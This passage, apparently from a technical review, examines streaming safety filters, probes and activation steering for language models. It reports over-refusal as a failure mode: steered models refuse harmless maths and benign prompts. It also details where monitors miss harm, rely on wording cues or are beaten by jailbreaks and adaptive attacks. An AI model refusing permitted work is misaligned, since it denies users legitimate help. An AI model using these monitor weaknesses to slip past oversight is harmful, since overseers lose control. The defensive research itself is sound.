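Other teams have measured timing in different ways, and their results can't be compared directly. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses 813 responses in which annotators marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence. In 86.0% of them, the first token that the streaming Qwen3Guard flagged was in the marked sentence.

The Qwen team also tested 569 samples that include the model's reasoning before its answer. The filter detected the harm within 128 tokens in 66.8% of them. The team attributes the weaker result to the loose, informal style of reasoning text. In the remaining third, the filter missed the harm or took more than 128 tokens, which is enough for a paragraph of instructions.

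Li and colleagues found that their monitor stopped harmful responses after an average of 18% of the tokens. It stopped about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their length and over 80% within the first 30%. Harmful responses in FineHarm average about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words. The 18% average shows how much text a user might see, but not whether the monitor stopped early or late, because it isn't compared with the point where the harm begins.

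Fang and colleagues, who built NExT-Guard, tested timing most directly. They had people mark the harmful tokens in 300 responses from their test sets, chosen because the harmful part was easy to locate. They then compared the position of the first marked token with where each filter stopped. NExT-Guard's stopping points were distributed much like the first marked tokens. The streaming Qwen3Guard and the Streaming Content Monitor, which both learned from token labels, stopped too early, often near the start of the response.

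This doesn't contradict the Qwen team's 86.0%. In the sentence "To get in without a key, you first need a crowbar", a flag at "get" is a hit if the whole sentence counts as harmful, but it is too early if the harm starts at "crowbar". The training labels may also explain part of the result, because Li and colleagues labelled every content word in a harmful sentence as harmful, so their monitor learned to flag words before the harmful detail appears.

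Fang and colleagues' test compares the overall spread of stopping points, so a filter that stops too early on some responses and too late on others could still match the onsets well. The test responses also contain clear-cut harmful passages, which probably makes the timing easier to get right than in responses that turn harmful gradually.

Whether an early stop is a mistake depends on the filter's purpose. StreamGuard, the forecasting filter of Kavumba and colleagues, is supposed to act before the first harmful token. If a filter is meant to detect harm in text already generated, an early flag suggests that it is reacting to the prompt or to a sensitive keyword, and such reactions will also cause false alarms on harmless answers.

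### A cheap check followed by an expensive one

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ reduces false alarms by getting a second opinion. This arrangement is called a cascade. A linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. It then combines the two logits:

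z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the system blocks a response when the combined logit is above 0. If the probe gives a suspicious exchange a logit of 2 and the classifier gives it −4, the combined logit is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so the response continues.

A flag from the probe only triggers another check, so the probe's threshold can be low enough to catch nearly everything suspicious. In Cunningham and colleagues' month-long test on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of all exchanges to the classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges.

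A second check helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, and the probe and the classifiers tend to make different mistakes. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more of the testers' attacks than combining two separate classifiers did.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. The table shows how much computing each one uses relative to the oldest. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions about weapons.

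| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of a probe and a classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the single classifier and 8 times less than the earlier cascade. Most of the saving over the earlier cascade comes from replacing its first stage, a small language model that screened all traffic and accounted for about 77% of the compute. The probe removes nearly all of that. It also passes on about 5.5% of traffic instead of 10%, which cuts the second stage's compute almost in half. Together, these two changes account for the whole drop from 27.8 to 3.5.

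Cunningham and colleagues' final system had a refusal rate of 0.05%, compared with 0.073% for their own system with the older design. This is a smaller improvement than in their main comparison, which uses the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the original Constitutional Classifiers. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% also includes any real attacks in the traffic, so the share of harmless exchanges refused by mistake may be lower.

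The team had testers make about 198,000 attempts to break the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined here as a single method that gets answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

These results show that the system is hard to break, but not that it is more secure than the earlier cascade. If it had the earlier cascade's rate of 0.009 serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts, testers would find between one and two in 198,000 attempts on average, and would have an almost 50% chance of finding one or none. The evidence that the system needs far less computation is much stronger.

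The cascade also depends on the probe to detect attacks. Exchanges that the probe scores below the first threshold never reach the classifier, so a better classifier can't catch the attacks the probe misses.

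## Redirecting the output instead of stopping it

A filter that stops a response leaves the user with a partial answer or a notice in its place. Two other methods let the model continue the response. In rollback, the software deletes the last few dozen tokens and the model generates that part again. In steering, the software changes the model's activations to alter the tokens it generates next.

Suppose a filter flags "To get in without a key, you first need a crowbar". Stopping the response leaves those words on the screen, unless the software has delayed the display. Rollback deletes them, and the model might write "I can't help with breaking in" instead. Steering keeps them and changes only what follows. Rollback works with any filter, including a separate guard model, but steering needs access to the internals of the model generating the text.

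### Going back and writing again

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, describe a rollback system that works as follows:

1. The newest 40 tokens wait in a buffer that the user can't see. As the model writes, the oldest tokens leave the buffer and appear on the screen.
2. After every 20 new tokens, a guard model checks the prompt and the whole response so far, including the buffer.
3. If the guard flags the text, the software empties the buffer and returns the model to its state 40 tokens earlier.
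4. The model writes 40 replacement tokens and the guard checks again, for up to five attempts.

Having the same model rewrite its output achieves little by itself. With no intervention, 12.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's responses to BeaverTails prompts were harmful, compared with 10.1% with rollback and plain rewriting. The model probably tends to produce similar text again because the prompt and the opening haven't changed. The loop also ends as soon as the guard approves a rewrite, which favours harmful text that the guard misses. If every rewrite is harmful and the guard independently misses 10% of them, there is a 41% chance that one of five rewrites gets through.

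Hu and colleagues did better with a method they call introspection. The model receives the prompt, its own flagged response and an instruction to criticise itself, and the criticism starts with "oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The criticism fills the empty buffer, and the response continues from there. This lowered the harmful share to 4.5%, compared with 5.8% for the instruction alone and 6.1% for the opening phrase alone. Quality dropped slightly. A judge preferred the response to one from GPT-4o 56.0% of the time, compared with 58.3% for plain rewriting. The user also sees the answer stop partway and apologise.

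For the same waiting time, a longer buffer reduces harmful output more than repeated attempts do. When Hu and colleagues allowed about 120 tokens of waiting, longer buffers brought the harmful share down to about 1%, while repeated attempts with a 20-token buffer left it at about 4.5%. A longer buffer removes more of the text that was leading towards harm. Quality declined gradually with both approaches.

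The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* tests this system with the 4-billion-parameter streaming guard, a 40-token buffer and up to five attempts. Qwen3-4B generates the responses, and about 90% of the test prompts are harmful. The table also shows results for a version of Qwen3-4B that the Qwen team retrained with rewards for responses that the full-text guard judged safe and another model judged helpful.

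| Qwen3-4B | Safe responses, original | With rollback | After retraining | Waiting with rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 47.5% | 85.7% | 86.5% | 70.1 tokens |
| With reasoning | 43.8% | 72.0% | 83.4% | 101.0 tokens |

A large Qwen model judged these responses. WildGuard rated more of the rollback responses safe, at 95.7% without reasoning and 88.9% with it. The judge's quality score also rose, from 50.0 to 66.4 without reasoning. If the judge scored quality on the same mostly harmful prompts, the increase may only reflect higher scores for refusals.

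Rollback probably did worse with reasoning because the flags came late. The streaming guard detects harm more slowly in reasoning text, and a rollback can delete only what is still in the buffer. If the flag comes 100 tokens after the harm begins, 60 harmful tokens stay in the response and the model continues from them. Retraining doesn't depend on when a flag comes, and it lost only 3 points with reasoning. But an operator can add rollback to a model without changing its weights.

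Hu and colleagues include in the waiting figures the first 40 tokens, which have to fill the buffer before the user sees anything. The other 30 tokens in the first row then amount to about three rewrites for every four responses. Ordinary traffic would trigger far fewer rewrites, so the average wait would be close to 40 tokens, or a quarter of a second for a chatbot that writes 160 tokens per second. These figures leave out the time the guard takes.

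### Steering only when a detector fires

The simplest kind of steering adds the same list of numbers to the activations at every token:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a direction associated with a behaviour such as refusal, and α sets the strength. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) found v by pairing 100 ordinary instructions with typical openings of refusals and of helpful answers. For example, they paired "Explain dark matter" with both "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me". They recorded the activations at these openings and took the direction that best separated the two groups.

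Steering of this kind makes a model refuse almost everything. In one of their examples, the steered model declined to name two countries that use the euro. Their method, CAST, therefore adds a gate:

h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) × αv

The condition direction c comes from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. The projection, proj_c h, is the part of h that lies along c. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The gate f is 1 if the similarity is above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. In some layers the rule is reversed, and f is 1 when the similarity is below θ.

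Suppose each token is represented by only two numbers, with c = (1, 0), v = (0, 1), α = 2 and θ = 0.7. For h = (4, 3), the projection is (4, 0) and the similarity is 16 / (5 × 4) = 0.8. This is above θ, so the gate opens and h becomes (4, 5). For h = (3, 4), the similarity is 0.6, which is below θ, so h stays the same.

The gate is a detector with a threshold, so it has the usual weaknesses of a detector. In some low-resource languages, for example, the threshold has to be reset using a few labelled examples. In principle, a streaming filter's token scores could open the gate in the middle of a response. But according to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which compares CAST with another method, CAST's released code checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt. It therefore can't respond to an answer that turns harmful after an innocent-looking prompt.

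### Shifting selected SAE features

CC-Delta, published in February 2026, uses a sparse autoencoder to choose the steering direction. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, start from about 2,000 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair is a harmful request, and the other contains the same request inside a jailbreak, such as an order to play a villain. The method has four steps:

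1. For the tokens of the request itself, compute the average value of every SAE feature in both versions.
2. Subtract the jailbreak average from the plain one.
3. Keep the features that differ consistently across the pairs, according to a statistical test, and rank them by the typical difference divided by its spread.
4. While the model runs, shift the chosen features by their average difference.

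Steering changes the feature values to z′ = z + α(m ⊙ Δ), where z is the list of original values, Δ is the list of average differences, m is a list with 1 for each chosen feature and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. This moves the model's representation of the request back towards what it would be without the jailbreak. In Llama 3.1 8B, the jailbreaks had weakened all 25 top-ranked features, so steering strengthens them again.

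The SAE's decoder only computes weighted sums, so the shift always adds the same vector to the activations. CC-Delta is therefore h′ = h + v with an unusual v, and an operator doesn't need to run the SAE in production. CC-Delta also has no gate, so it steers harmless conversations too.

Assogba and colleagues compared CC-Delta with steering based on average differences in the raw activations at the same layer. They used four models, twelve fixed attacks and one adaptive attack, which rewrites its prompt after seeing the model's replies. CC-Delta offered a better balance of safety and ability on all four models, especially against kinds of attack it had not learned from. With losses in general knowledge, instruction following and fluency limited to 10 points each, CC-Delta raised the safety score on the fixed attacks by 6 to 17 points out of 100, compared with 0 to 14 for raw steering.

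These gains are smaller than those from OpenAI's moderation service, an ordinary filter that raised the same safety scores by 15 to 28 points when applied to the prompts, without changing the model. The comparison favors the filter because it doesn't count the harmless prompts that the filter blocks. Against the adaptive attack, CC-Delta beat the service on three of the four models, but only when the limit on losses rose to 25 points.

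At the strongest settings, CC-Delta's safety score reaches 99 on every model, but fluency falls to between 0 and 20 out of 100, and much of the output scored as safe is unreadable.

### What steering damages

Steering towards refusal makes models refuse more harmless requests. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports that refusals rose by 10 to 18 percentage points on two collections of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A gate should prevent this, but it can also fail. When *AlphaSteer* (2025) tested CAST, accuracy on two sets of maths problems fell to 0% on every model, because the prompts fell on the harmful side of the gate's threshold and the models refused to solve them. Lee and colleagues had used general instructions as their harmless examples, which may not show where maths problems fall. *AlphaSteer* proposes a competing method, and a better-tuned gate might have avoided the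 problem.

General tests can miss this kind of damage. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected prompts that had drawn harmful answers from a model. For each one, they generated 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless prompts with the same structure or the same alarming words. They then tested four steering methods, including CAST, on four models. A steered model could refuse many of the harmless prompts while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed.

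Steering can also harm other abilities. In *Constitutional adapters*, it caused little or no loss in general knowledge and school maths, but some interventions reduced success at coding and using software tools. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found that a steering strength chosen to protect one set of abilities can still damage others.

In the most careful comparison of raw and SAE steering, *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (July 2026), Luo, Liang and Xuan strengthened refusal in Gemma 2 9B either by adding a raw direction or by boosting refusal-related SAE features. They matched the size of the change to the activations, so neither method could look gentler just because it was weaker. Without steering, the model complied with 91% of the harmful prompts and solved 70% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions.

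| Relative size of change | Harmful compliance, raw | Harmful compliance, SAE | Maths solved, raw | Maths solved, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 36% | 17% | 67% | 51% |
| 0.30 | 29% | 12% | 68% | 40% |
| 0.47 | 14% | 0.4% | 68% | 4% |

SAE steering suppressed harmful answers more strongly than raw steering, but it also reduced the model's maths accuracy more. Bringing harmful compliance down to 30% lowered maths accuracy by 3 points with raw steering and by 19 points with SAE steering.

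This looks like the opposite of the CC-Delta result, but Luo and colleagues picked the features closest to the refusal direction, whereas CC-Delta picks those that jailbreaks change. Assogba and colleagues also didn't test CC-Delta on maths, and MMLU may not be sensitive enough to substitute for a maths test. In the first row of the table, SAE steering lowered the MMLU score by 6 points and the maths score by 19. CC-Delta may therefore do more damage than its published scores show.

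Luo and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, weakening refusal. Steering with SAE features seemed more efficient than raw steering when the raw version changed all layers. When raw steering changed only the SAE's layer, it was more efficient on Gemma 2 9B. The CC-Delta comparison avoids this mismatch because both methods act on the same layer.

Steering one behaviour often changes others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found significant links in 33% to 50% of the pairs of behaviours it tested on three models, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. On Gemma 3 4B, steering the model's initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent affected 9. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that models that reason in writing are also harder to steer, because the reasoning partly counteracts the shift.

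### What a detector's mistake costs

If a filter wrongly flags a harmless answer about the history of poisons and the software cuts the response, the user loses the rest of it. With rollback, the user may only wait for another 40 tokens, unless the guard makes the same mistake again. If each rewrite has a 20% chance of another false flag, all five rewrites are flagged in 0.03% of cases. If the subject itself triggers the guard and the chance is 90%, all five are flagged in 59% of cases, and the operator must then either cut a harmless answer or let flagged text through. Introspection adds the risk that the model will apologise for a harmless answer and then refuse to continue it.

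When a false alarm triggers strong steering, the model refuses, which has much the same effect as cutting the response. With weak steering, the user may get a complete, fluent answer that contains a calculation mistake, with no sign that a filter intervened. Operators can count cut responses and rewrites, but they would have to test the steered model's answers to find these mistakes.

If the filter flags harmful text late, stopping the output at least prevents any more of it. Rollback can also remove the last 40 tokens. Steering removes nothing, and the model continues with its own harmful text in its context, which may make more harmful text likely. If the filter misses the harm altogether, it triggers none of these three responses. Steering that is always on, rather than triggered by a flag, still has some effect, but it also causes side effects in every harmless conversation.

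The best threshold therefore depends on what the system does after a flag. A filter that triggers one rewrite in 5% of harmless responses delays responses by an average of two tokens, which few users would notice. The same filter would be unusable if each flag ended the response. With steering, the operator must choose the threshold and the steering strength together, because stronger steering makes each false alarm more damaging.

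## What happens on inputs unlike the training data

A threshold that works on one collection of text can fail on another. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) describes a probe threshold that blocked 1% of general instructions but 26% of the harmless prompts in a different collection. In the same paper, a probe on an early layer separated two sets of harmless prompts from each other (AUROC 0.866) better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones (0.643), so it was mostly detecting topics. A probe on a middle layer separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.933.

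A probe can learn any cue that separates harmful from harmless examples in its training data, even one unrelated to harm. If most of the harmful examples are questions and most of the harmless ones are instructions, a probe can score well by detecting questions. It will then flag harmless questions and pass harmful instructions. Several studies have tested whether probes detect harm or only its usual wording. Nearly all of them used prompts, so their results apply only partly to filters that check a model's responses.

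### Cues in the wording

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on the last layer's activations at the last token of the prompt, in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless training examples came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions. The table shows the range of accuracy across the models.

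| Harmful training prompts | New prompts from the same collections | Dolly (all harmless) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

Wang and colleagues summarise the drop in accuracy as 15 to 99 percentage points, but it was 4 to 21 points on harmless prompts and 56 to 99 on harmful ones. The probes classified most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, so they missed most of the harmful ones. A likely reason is that the harmful training prompts are mostly questions, while HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions, like Alpaca. The results also depend on the threshold. If the harmful prompts still scored above the harmless ones, a lower threshold would have caught more of them, but these figures don't show whether they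 did.

A second experiment tested the effect of wording directly. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt but kept its grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o then changed the structure of the rewrites but kept their content, the probes flagged at most 17% of them. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts, which use alarming words in innocent requests, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

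A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on data similar to its training data, usually above 95%. So a probe's high accuracy on such data isn't evidence that it detects anything beyond vocabulary.

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, and the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. They conclude that the models can recognize harm but the probes fail to use that ability. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because asking the question changes the activations, and the test left out the rewritten prompts that the probes had misclassified.

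The researchers consider shallow learning inherent to probing, since logistic regression and a small neural network also failed on the rewrites. But none of the classifiers was trained on harmless prompts worded like the harmful ones, so training did not discourage them from relying on wording. A fairer test would add such prompts to the training data.

### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

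Schwarz (2026) ran that test in *The Entanglement Wall*. The main data set, Twin-70, contains 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair are similar in topic and form, but one asks for something harmful and the other for legitimate work. For example, one might ask for help adapting a malicious program for an attack, and the other for help analysing it during an authorised investigation.

The main probe was simple. Schwarz took 100 harmful AdvBench requests and 100 harmless Alpaca requests, and kept the highest value of each activation across the tokens of each request. The probe's direction is the difference between the two group averages:

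v = (μ_harm − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harm − μ_harmless‖

The score is v · z, where z is the list of highest values for a new request. Schwarz set the threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 AdvBench requests. The table shows the range across five models.

| | AdvBench and XSTest | Twin-70 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Harmful requests caught | 94.4–97.8% | 94.3–100% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 0–1.2% | 68.6–98.6% |

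On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests, even though it had almost no false alarms on XSTest.

Within each pair, the harmful request still scored higher 83% to 93% of the time, but a single threshold may not work across pairs. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests about malware score 9 and 7, and those about locks score 5 and 3. A threshold of 8 misses the harmful request about locks, and a threshold of 4 blocks the harmless one about malware. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate was 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

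Other classifiers trained on the same 200 requests blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

Training on the pairs solved most of the problem. On the three models tested, probes trained on some of the pairs reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on the rest. Probes trained on Twin-70 also scored 0.930 to 0.982 on two separate collections of pairs. The activations therefore contain the distinction, but the probes had not learned it from the broad training data.

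It is less clear whether these probes learned meaning. A word-count classifier trained on the pairs reached 0.955, and adding activations to the word counts did not measurably improve it. Language models wrote the requests, which may have left regular differences in wording. A GPT-5.6 model checked all 450 pairs in the study's four collections and labeled 93% as having the same topic but only 72% as having a similar form. But word-count classifiers that were not trained on pairs scored only 0.535 to 0.567, close to guessing, so the original probes did carry over something beyond vocabulary.

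Writing matched pairs for every topic would take a lot of work, but a broader training set also helped. Schwarz fitted two other kinds of probe on 3,008 requests from 43 categories. Both correct for directions in which activations vary a lot whether or not a request is harmful. With thresholds chosen on separate requests, they caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in Twin-70 and blocked 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On the three other collections, they caught 56% to 91% and blocked 5% to 14%. The setup differed from the main probe's in several ways, so the improvement can't be attributed to the data alone.

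### Judging the request or copying the refusal

A probe on a chatbot's own activations could also score well by predicting whether the chatbot is about to refuse, rather than by detecting harm. Chatbots usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so both kinds of probe would get similar scores on ordinary tests. But a probe that predicts refusals would miss the harmful requests that the chatbot answers, which are the ones the filter needs to catch.

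*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that the two signals occur at different tokens. Harmfulness is readable at the last token of the user's request, and refusal at the last token before the reply, after a few fixed formatting tokens. The paper proposes a filter called Latent Guard that uses the harmfulness signal, and reports that it performs about as well as Llama Guard. Latent Guard compares the activations h in each layer with the average harmful prompt, μ₊, and the average harmless one, μ₋:

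score = average over layers of [cos(h, μ₊) − cos(h, μ₋)]

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, October 2026) tested this idea on 15 models. It compared 38 readers, each a combination of a scoring method, a training set and one of the two token positions, on 2,248 prompts whose wording points to the wrong answer. Some were harmful requests in slang or with a respectable justification, and others were harmless requests with a violent word or two.

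All the activation readers scored at least 0.998 on familiar prompts. For the reworded ones, Mishra and colleagues set each threshold so that the reader flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused, typically 4.5%, and then counted the harmful prompts it caught. The table gives medians over the 15 models. The readers at the end of the request, the word counts and the sentence embeddings all trained on 2,000 examples per class, while Latent Guard before the reply used its original 100 per class.

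| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | – | 32% |
| Word counts | 0.75 | 24% |
| Latent Guard, end of request | 0.65 | 24% |
| Linear probe, end of request | 0.81 | 32% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | 0.79 | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 0.78 | 44% |

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a small separate model computes from the text. A classifier using these embeddings did as well as the linear probe, even though it had no access to the chatbot's activations. At the end of the request, only the word counts and Latent Guard did clearly worse than the model's own refusals.

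The reader just before the reply did best, but it was mostly reading the model's decision. To show this, the researchers took pairs of models, A and B, and selected the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let π_AB be the AUROC with which A's reader predicts A's refusals on those prompts, and π_BA the same for B. The statistic is

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

If both readers use only the text and rank the prompts identically, B fails wherever A succeeds, so a π_AB of 0.7 means a π_BA of 0.3, and Π is 0. If each reader follows its own model, values such as 0.8 and 0.7 give a Π of 0.5. On a separate set of 1,048 prompts, Latent Guard had a Π of 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. The probability that the model's first word begins a refusal, which measures the decision directly, had a Π of 0.45.

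The same pattern held across all 38 readers on the reworded prompts. Readers with a Π of 0.25 or more caught 4 to 10 percentage points more harmful prompts than the refusals did, while those with a Π of 0.18 or less gained at most 3 points. No reader had a Π between 0.18 and 0.25. Adding more harm labels made the linear probe applied just before the reply less effective. Its 8-point gain over the refusals with 100 examples per class became a 2.5-point loss with 2,000, as training moved it away from the refusal signal.

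Part of the gain comes from how the researchers counted refusals. They searched each reply for stock refusal phrases, so a reply that declined in other words counted as an answer. They checked 135 replies to harmful prompts that had been counted as answers, and only 13 gave harmful help. Flagging the other 122 makes a filter look better than the model's own refusals but prevents little harm.

A filter that copies the model's decision whether to refuse also copies its mistakes. Qwen3-8B refused to write a three-step plan to "assassinate procrastination", and only the filter that reads the model's internal features just before the reply flagged that harmless prompt.

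Activations had one clear advantage over sentence embeddings, on harmful requests with a respectable justification. On these, the linear probe at the end of the request scored 0.11 higher in AUROC and was ahead in all 15 models. Setting the probe's threshold on harmless prompts with alarming words made it much better at passing such prompts, but at that threshold it flagged 59% of the harmless prompts that imitated the style of a jailbreak.

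Mishra and colleagues quote an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.69 for Schwarz's matched pairs, but the current version of Schwarz's study reports 0.701 to 0.860. The lower figures probably come from an earlier version. Mishra and colleagues' own conclusion covers only probes that read a single token, because they didn't test probes that combine many tokens, as most streaming filters do.

### Longer prompts and conversations

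Google's work on Gemini provides the best evidence that better probe designs can help with some kinds of shift away from the training data. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations about cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens.

Averaging the scores of all tokens can hide a short attack in a very long prompt. If ten tokens score 5 and a million others score −2, the average is still almost exactly −2. An attention probe instead uses a weighted average and learns which tokens to weight more heavily. This gave only a limited improvement, because the combined weight of a million other tokens can still exceed that of the ten attack tokens.

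The design that the team selected for further tests takes weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest:

score = max over t of (αₜ₋₉vₜ₋₉ + … + αₜvₜ) / (αₜ₋₉ + … + αₜ)

Here vⱼ is the harm score of token j and αⱼ its learned weight. In the example, the best window contains the ten suspicious tokens and scores 5, however long the prompt is. (The actual probe has ten sets of weights and scores.)

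| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms, harmless multi-turn security talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
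| Attention, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The windowed probe handled long prompts almost as well as the attention probe trained on them, and training on long prompts was 22 times as expensive. A suitable probe design can therefore replace some of the training data. The percentages in the last column are consistent with a test set of only 61 conversations, so small differences there mean little.

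The linear probe with a moving average is the closest to a streaming filter, because it raises an alarm if the average is high at any point. It caught nearly all the long attacks but also flagged three-quarters of the harmless security conversations. Kramár and colleagues trained this probe on plain averages and added the moving average afterwards. Training with the moving average, as Cunningham and colleagues did, may avoid many of these false alarms.

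Multi-turn attacks, which begin innocently and become malicious over several turns, were harder to classify correctly than long inputs. The windowed probe missed 26% of these attacks even though its training data included similar conversations. No detector was best on every test. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest overall error at 2.0%, compared with 2.6% for the windowed probe and 6.2% for the plain linear probe, but the windowed probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini.

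The team also trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the run that did best on validation data. This lowered the error measure by a median of only 0.003 compared with a typical run, while switching from the plain linear probe to the best design lowered it by 0.039. None of these designs solves deliberate evasion, since attackers who adapt to a filter still often succeed.

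### From prompts to responses

All these negative results concern prompts. Kramár and colleagues also monitored only what users sent and didn't test whether their probes could flag a response partway through.

Responses should be easier to classify than requests. Two requests about the same malware may differ in only a few words, but the answers will usually differ much more, because one contains working instructions and the other an analysis. A response filter also can't do well by treating a planned refusal as a sign of harm, since the refusal is harmless and the filter should let it through.

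In Schwarz's study, a method that used activations at generated tokens reached AUROCs of 0.88, 0.95 and 0.93 on Twin-70 for three models, compared with 0.70, 0.75 and 0.81 for the main probe on the prompts. The publishers of two of these models had modified them to refuse less, so refusals probably don't explain the whole improvement. But the method also used different reference data and formatting. It still scored prompts by what the user had asked for, so it didn't test whether a filter can find harmful content in a response.

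Response filters can also learn shortcuts. The first guard from Lenin and colleagues scored answers mostly by their prompts, and Mishra and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Feng and others that found guard models relying on signs of refusal. A change of style can make filters perform worse too. The streaming Qwen3Guard was slower on reasoning text, although SIREN still beat Llama Guard 3 on such text.

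The failure rates from the prompt studies therefore can't be applied to response filters, but response filters probably share the underlying weakness. If every training response about poisons is harmful, a filter can learn to detect the subject instead of the instructions. The most informative test would use harmful and harmless responses to the same prompt, on subjects absent from the training data, with a threshold chosen beforehand. Lenin and colleagues tested matched responses, and Schwarz tested fixed thresholds on new topics, but a test of a streaming filter would need to combine the two.

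### New models and new hardware

A probe can also receive unfamiliar activations from familiar text if the developer has changed the model or how it runs. Khatri and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.99 on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests and harmless lookalikes, but they tested only Llama-3.1-8B. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), Khatri describes a follow-up with Chan, *Do All LLMs Know When They're Being Harmful?* (2026), that reproduced such probes across several model families.

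Reproducing a probe on another model shows that the method isn't limited to Llama, but it doesn't show that the probe can handle new kinds of text. For example, when Mishra and colleagues tested Latent Guard on WildJailbreak, whose prompts it had not trained on, its miss rate and false alarm rate added up to between 0.78 and 0.96 on every model, compared with 1.0 for random guessing.

The same model can produce slightly different activations for the same text. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. The order often depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests a processor handles together.

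Khatri measured the effect with 768 probes on three models, using different batch sizes and number formats. Between runs, 0.076% of the probes' classifications changed at the end of the prompt, and 2.8% changed at the 20th generated token.

Most of this increase came from changes in the generated text. A tiny rounding difference can decide which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks, and the response then continues differently. With bfloat16, a common format that keeps only two or three significant digits, changing the batch size changed the 20th token in 25% of responses. Across all settings, 12.9% of verdicts at that token changed when the text had diverged, compared with 0.15% when it hadn't.

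Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy, because about as many verdicts went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. At the 20th token, accuracy changed by only 0.31 percentage points.

The probes classified film reviews and spam, not harmful text. The correct answer depended only on the prompt, so whenever two runs disagreed, one was wrong. A safety filter may be right to classify two runs differently if their responses differ. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive to rounding, because they have to keep false alarms very low on harder examples.

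To check why a filter flagged a response, an operator should score the stored text again instead of generating a new one. If the verdicts must match exactly, a more precise number format also helps. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

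## Detection scores in different languages

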